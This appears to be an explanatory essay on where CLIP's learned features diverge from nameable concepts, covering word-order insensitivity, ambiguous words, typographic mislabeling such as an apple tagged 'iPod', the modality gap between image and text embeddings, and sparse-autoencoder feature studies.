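A suitable experiment could start from the encoders that Liu and colleagues trained. Researchers would draw units at random from the last few blocks of each encoder and record their responses to photographs, drawings and printed words for the same concepts. People who don't know which encoder a unit comes from would judge whether it responds to a concept in all three formats. A third encoder, trained to generate the same captions, would separate the effect of the text from that of the contrastive loss. Ten million images may be too few to produce the most striking units, though. A character mentioned in one caption in 100,000 would appear only about 100 times, so the test would have to focus on common concepts or use a much larger training set.

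## Where CLIP's features and nameable concepts come apart

CLIP matches pictures with captions well but does badly on some things that any caption writer could describe. Some of its features follow a word's spelling or second meaning instead of the intended concept, and others seem to have no word at all. A careful version of the four-step argument predicts several of these mismatches.

### Who does what to whom

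CLIP gives a photograph of a horse in a pasture a high score with a caption that mentions a horse and grass, and it makes surprisingly little difference which one the caption says is eating the other. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) measured this with more than 50,000 test cases. In one test, the model chooses between two captions that differ only in the order of the objects, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Another model, BLIP, gave the second of these captions a probability of 81%. A second test swaps adjectives, for example pairing "a crouched cat and an open door" with "an open cat and a crouched door". CLIP scored 63% on the first test and 62% on the second, where guessing would give 50%.

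The contents of training batches explain much of CLIP's insensitivity to word order. Suppose one web caption in a million describes a cat chasing a dog. A picture of a dog chasing a cat would then appear alongside the reversed caption in only about 3% of batches of 32,768. In the other 97%, the words "dog", "cat" and "chasing" are enough to pick the right caption, whatever their order. Even when the reversed caption appears, the gradient does little to separate the two captions if caption vectors are roughly sums of word vectors, because the two vectors are then nearly identical.

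Encoding who does what to whom also barely lowers the minimum loss. In most captions the words already make the roles clear. For example, a caption with "horse", "eating" and "grass" describes a horse eating grass. Encoding the roles helps only when both versions of a scene occur. If one caption in 10,000 describes such a scene, and both versions are equally common, encoding the roles lowers the minimum loss by at most $0.0001\times\ln 2\approx 0.00007$ nats. By the earlier rough estimate, encoding "red" lowered it by about 0.05 nats.

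Yuksekgonul and colleagues also checked whether retrieval, the task that contrastive training optimizes, requires word order. They shuffled the words of the captions in COCO and Flickr30k, and most of the models they tested became only a little less accurate at matching captions with images. The same happened when they cut each image into nine tiles and shuffled those. This makes it likely that a new model could reach CLIP's loss without any word order, but doesn't prove it, since the tested models were already trained.

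CLIP does not get roles right, although it would if the image embedding had to carry everything captions describe, which is the literal reading of the second step of the argument. But if the embedding keeps a detail only to the extent that the detail helps to pick the caption, roles should be among the last things CLIP learns to match.

### Information that the matching leaves unused

CLIP's vision encoder may record roles and attributes even when CLIP fails to match them to a caption. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* tests this with computer-generated scenes of two objects. CLIP first chose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, with 50% to 56% accuracy on three datasets. The researchers then trained a linear classifier for each kind of object to predict that object's attribute, such as the cube's color, from the image embedding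 alone. They tested the classifiers on combinations that weren't in the training data.

On one of the datasets, with eight possible colors, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for captions. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to recognize which attributes were present without tying them to objects. The same kind of classifier was right 66% of the time on the control's image embeddings and 85% on its text embeddings. The image result is therefore good evidence that CLIP encodes which color belongs to which object. The text result is weaker evidence because the control also did well on text.

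The researchers also repaired much of the matching of attributes to objects without changing either encoder. They trained one matrix $A$, using captions with swapped attributes as negatives, and replaced the score $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}$ with the cosine similarity of $\mathbf{x}$ and $A\mathbf{y}$. This improved the matching on real photographs too. CLIP's text encoder already ends in a matrix multiplication, which could absorb $A$, so ordinary training could have produced the repaired model. The most likely reason it didn't is that the improvement would have lowered the loss very little.

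The vision encoder has directions for "red cube" and "blue cube" that a classifier can find, but they aren't aligned with the text embeddings of the captions "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere".

### Training with harder negatives

If unrelated captions are the cause, adding related ones should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO and generated a false caption for each true one by swapping nouns, adjectives, verbs or phrases. They also added images that closely resemble those in the batch, with their captions. With $\mathbf{y}_j^-$ for the embedding of the false version of caption $j$, the image-to-text loss for image $i$ becomes

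$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j/\tau)+\sum_{j}\exp(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j^-/\tau)}.$$

Each image's negatives now include a scrambled version of its own caption, so the gradient always includes $\mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_i^-$, which reflects only word order. The researchers called the resulting model NegCLIP. Besides the tests of relations and attributes, they used two in which the model has to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions.

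| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 91% |

NegCLIP kept most of CLIP's accuracy on ordinary classification and retrieval. Its score on attributes improved by only nine points. Its largest gains are the hardest to interpret, because they may come partly from recognizing odd text, without any change in what the vision encoder represents. A text encoder can learn to give low scores, whatever the image, to scrambled captions such as "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair". A caption in which the grass eats the horse is also implausible for any image.

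The benchmark SugarCrepe avoids much of this problem by using false captions that are fluent and make sense. The single matrix $A$ also improved results on this benchmark without changing the image embeddings, which is more convincing evidence that the matching itself can improve.

Training on similar negatives doesn't seem to be enough to teach a model relations and word order. BLIP's training included wrong image-text pairs with high similarity. It scored 88% on attributes, but only 56% on relations expressed by verbs and not much above chance on word order. Similar images, such as two pictures of horses, need not have captions that use the same words in different roles.

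Trouble with counting probably has the same cause, because a batch rarely contains both "three giraffes" and "four giraffes". Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention earlier work in which vision-language models had this trouble. Yet Goh and colleagues found counting units in CLIP, and a sparse autoencoder trained on a related model learned a prominent feature for "two women". A model can have features for common quantities of common things without being able to count in general.

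### Words with more than one meaning

The third step, from words to concepts, isn't automatic, because one word can name two different things. Suppose three quarters of the pictures captioned "a crane" show the machine and one quarter show the bird, and that pictures of the two are equally common overall. The best score for the machine is then higher than the bird's by $\ln 3\approx1.1$, which at a temperature of 0.01 is a difference of 0.011 in cosine similarity. A perfectly trained CLIP would therefore give both kinds of picture nearly the same cosine similarity to the caption.

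Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for such cases systematically. They trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 features on the last layer of several CLIP models. They then estimated how much each feature $j$ contributes to the similarity $s$ between an image and a class name:

$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}.$$

Here $a_j$ is the feature's activation, and $R_j$ approximates how much the similarity would fall if the activation were zero. When the researchers set the highest-ranked features to zero, the similarity fell faster than with any other ranking they tried, so the estimate seems reasonable.

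For each ImageNet class, they recorded how much each feature usually contributed on pictures of that class. They then looked at other pictures that also scored highly for the class name, and flagged features that contributed more than three standard deviations above their usual level. They checked the results by hand and found more than 220 failures of four kinds: words with several meanings, compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", printed text in the image, and cues that merely tend to accompany the class. This count is a poor guide to how often CLIP fails, because they were searching for failures.

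If caption vectors are roughly additive, we would expect CLIP to have trouble with compound nouns. The vector for "Egyptian cat" would contain an "Egyptian" part, so any picture of Egypt could partly match it.

Comparing text prompts with linear classifiers trained on the same image embeddings tells us more about the vision encoder. The classifiers did better when a class name was ambiguous, so the image embedding must separate the two kinds of crane, and the ambiguity lies mainly in the text vector. Text prompts did better for cues that accompany a class. A classifier learns its weights from one dataset, including its accidental correlations, while a prompt's weights come from captions across the web.

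Dreyer and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin lesions treated a red background as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. Adding red to the images lowered the classifier's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. After the researchers retrained it with random changes along the "red" direction, the drop shrank from about 21 points to 5. The feature matched a nameable concept, redness, but the classifier used it for the wrong purpose.

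Printed words can also introduce ambiguity into the vision encoder itself. The clearest candidate is the unit that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* suggests that such units may be left over from early training, when the model couldn't yet tell similar strings apart, or may be an efficient way to pack several concepts into one unit.

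### An apple labeled "iPod"

Goh and colleagues tested how strongly printed words affect CLIP by labeling ordinary objects with the wrong names. Gizmodo reported that when they labeled an apple with a piece of paper with "iPod" on it, the model classified the apple as an iPod, with more confidence than it had classified the unlabeled apple as an apple.

In a larger test, the researchers printed a word eight times at fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted a success when CLIP's first choice became the class the word was meant to imitate. Without the printed words, CLIP classified 74.2% of the images correctly.

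| Printed text | Imitated class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

These rates are near the top of the range because the researchers had searched for effective words. They found some of them by examining what individual units respond to. One unit that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs, and OpenAI describes how adding such text to a picture of a dog can make the model classify it as a piggy bank. The unit helps to cause this error because it responds to both the text and the object.

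The printed word changes CLIP's image features. The success rates in the table come from linear classifiers on those features, with no text prompt involved, so the choice of captions can't explain them. Captions do matter when CLIP matches images to text, and Dreyer and colleagues found that prompts such as "an image of…" reduce errors from printed text. A list of class names also leaves out accurate descriptions such as "An apple with a paper label that reads iPod".

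Reading text in images is an efficient way to match captions. Suppose 2% of images show one of 100 equally common brand names, and their captions repeat it. Identifying the brand then lowers the minimum loss by up to $0.02\times\ln100\approx0.09$ nats, more than a thousand times the reduction from the reversible roles. Brand names are also fairly easy to recognize, since each has much the same shape on a shoe, a shop front and a billboard, so the gradient repeatedly strengthens the same letter features. According to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. The CLIP encoder was better at reading than DINO in the controlled comparison, which fits this explanation.

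The four-step argument predicts this behavior better than it predicts clean concepts. On the web, a picture with "pizza" printed on it very often has a caption about pizza, so a feature that responds to the printed word helps match images to captions. In the test, someone deliberately broke the usual link between the word and the object. The "meow" example shows that a printed word can be linked to an object by association as well as by name.

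### Features that respond only to images

Because CLIP compares images and captions in one space, one might expect a feature of that space to respond to both. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that most don't. They trained sparse autoencoders on COCO images and captions from four models, including CLIP and SigLIP. With $z_i$ for the activation of feature $i$, they computed the share of its activity that comes from images:

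$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}.$$

A feature that responds equally to images and text scores 0.5, and one that responds only to images scores 1. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, and features with these scores accounted for almost all of the total activation.

This finding concerns the features that matter most for reconstructing the embeddings. In a dictionary of 4,096 features for SigLIP 2, the 512 most active ones accounted for about 99% of the activation. They were reproducible, with an average similarity of 0.92 between training runs, compared with 0.16 for the whole dictionary. Some rare features represent nameable things, such as yaks, but a new run may not find them again. If a rare concept is missing from such a dictionary, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

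At face value, the result seems to count against the claim that captions shape image features, since most image features would have no counterpart in text. But most of Sparse CLIP's features respond to both images and text, so the pattern isn't inevitable. How much the pattern matters for ordinary CLIP depends on why its image and text embeddings lie apart.

### Why the modality gap exists

Image embeddings lie closer to each other than to text embeddings, and a linear classifier can tell the two groups apart almost perfectly. Researchers call this the modality gap. Liang and colleagues (2022) found that the two encoders place their outputs in separate narrow cones when training starts, because their weights are random, and that the loss then doesn't bring the cones together. Schrodi and colleagues (2024) attributed the gap to an information imbalance, since an image contains much that its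 caption omits.

Mager and colleagues showed that the contrastive loss can create a gap even when neither side has more information and the embeddings begin in the same place. They used no text and trained two encoders, starting from identical weights, on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the centers of the two groups of embeddings moved 0.75 apart, and a classifier identified which encoder an embedding came from with 100% accuracy. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07, and the classifier soon did no better than chance.

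Their explanation starts with pairs the model gets wrong. Suppose a wrong caption has a similarity of 0.30 and the right one 0.27. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss from these two captions is about 3.0 nats. If the encoders can't correct the order, they can lower the loss by moving all similarities closer together. Halving the difference lowers it to about 1.7 nats. When every caption has nearly the same similarity to an image, the captions form a tight cluster at some distance from it.

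This doesn't rule out the other causes in CLIP itself. Missing information in captions could be one reason the model gets some pairs wrong, and the low temperature could then turn those errors into a gap. But the gap evidently isn't needed for good matching. In one experiment, Mager and colleagues used pairs of images or pairs of captions for about 1% of the negative comparisons. When they fine-tuned CLIP this way on COCO, its gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.12, while the share of images with the right caption ranked first stayed at 75.8%. ImageNet accuracy rose from 51.9% to 54.0%.

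A feature that mainly marks an input as an image may be a by-product of the loss at low temperature, so it is not evidence of a rich visual concept that lacks a name.

### Whether image-only features have partners in text

Papadimitriou and colleagues qualify their own finding by noting that a feature can be active only for images and still point along a direction that images and captions share. This can happen because a sparse autoencoder sets weak activations to zero. Suppose photographs of surfboards reach 0.35 along a "surfboard" direction, captions about surfboards reach 0.28, and the cutoff is 0.30. The feature is then active for the photographs but not the captions, although both lie far along the same direction.

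To test this, the researchers used each feature's direction to tell images from captions. Many directions did barely better than chance, especially in CLIP, so they can't be what separates the two groups. But the reply fails for the directions that separated images from text perfectly, which were generally among the most active.

Accuracy near chance is still weaker support than it looks. A direction for motion blur, for example, might be active in 1% of images and never in a caption. Its best possible accuracy at telling images from captions would be 50.5%, because it is inactive on all captions and the other 99% of images. A rare, purely visual feature would therefore pass the test as easily as a feature with a counterpart in text.

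The *bridge score* looks for partners directly. For image feature $i$ and text feature $j$, with directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$, it is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j),$$

where the average runs over matching image-caption pairs. A high score means that the two features are often active together and point in similar directions. One visual feature for surfboards, for example, connects to a cluster of related text features. Adding up all the scores gives the average dot product of the reconstructed embeddings of matching pairs, so each score is one pair of features' contribution to that average.

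However, picking the right caption depends on how matching pairs differ from mismatched ones. Two features that are active almost everywhere can have a high bridge score even if they don't help distinguish any captions. Subtracting the same quantity for randomly paired images and captions would remove this effect. Papadimitriou and colleagues also show examples of image features with partners, but don't report how many lack one.

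Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) go further in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, arguing that the one-sided features were largely a product of the autoencoder. Thomas Fel is an author of both papers. The new method adds a small reward for giving an image and its caption similar activations, and most of the resulting features respond to both images and text. A few very active features respond to only one of the two, and these behave like constant offsets that produce much of the gap between image and text embeddings.

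The reward didn't seem to invent shared features in a test on artificial data whose features were known. When images and captions used different directions, the autoencoders with and without the reward both recovered the features' activation patterns with an accuracy of about 0.82. The reward raised accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52 when images and captions used the same directions, though 0.52 is still far from perfect recovery.

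They then removed all one-sided features and measured how much retrieval suffered:

| Model | Drop in recall, ordinary autoencoder | Drop in recall, aligned autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

This is the best available test of the reply. Removing the ordinary autoencoder's one-sided features lowered performance a lot in the smaller CLIP, so some of them did carry information that images and captions share. With the aligned autoencoder, the drop was close to zero for most models. Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared features carry the entire matching signal, but a drop of 0.125 for CLIP ViT-B/32 is too large to support that conclusion for every model.

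Retrieval also can't show that the remaining image-only features carry no visual information. Some respond to bad cropping, which is visible in a picture but seldom mentioned in its caption. The four-step argument allows such features, since an encoder can reach a low loss without discarding extra detail.

### Visual detail before the output

Inside the encoder, there is even more room for features that don't match nameable concepts. A Vision Transformer in CLIP builds its final embedding from one vector, the class token, and discards the vectors for the individual patches after the last block. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on those patch vectors to test whether their features depend on local or wider context.

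One test compared where a feature was active in two crops of the same picture, shifted by one patch, within the area the crops share. A feature for fur, for example, should stay on the dog in both crops. Other features moved to different patches in the shared area even though the pixels there had not changed, so their activation must depend on the surroundings or on the patch's position. In the dictionary for CLIP ViT-B/16, 17,329 features counted as stable and 7,247 as unstable.

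Ro and colleagues then removed each group from the patch vectors and trained linear classifiers or predictors on what was left:

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Error in estimated depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 74.8% | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| Without unstable features | 75.5% | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| Without stable features | 64.9% | 11.7 | 0.948 |

Segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, depended heavily on the stable features in all three CLIP models tested. Results for image classification were less consistent. In a ViT-L/14 with higher-resolution input, removing either group of features improved classification.

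The stable features tended to respond to recognizable objects or visual properties. The unstable ones were often hard to describe from the images that activated them most, and they were especially active on a few patches with unusually large activations. Earlier work had linked such patches to collecting information about the whole image. The unstable features are plausible candidates for features without a name, but instability alone doesn't prove that a feature has no name, because a feature for "wedding" could also depend on the whole scene and appear on almost any patch.

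CLIP's loss does not depend on these final patch vectors. In earlier layers, the class token attends to the patches, so training can favor local features that are useful to the final embedding even if they match no word in a caption. For example, a detector for one stroke of a letter helps the model read "pizza", though no caption mentions the stroke. The segmentation results show that much local detail survives up to the last block, but not how much of it the final embedding loses, because Ro and colleagues did not test that embedding on its own.
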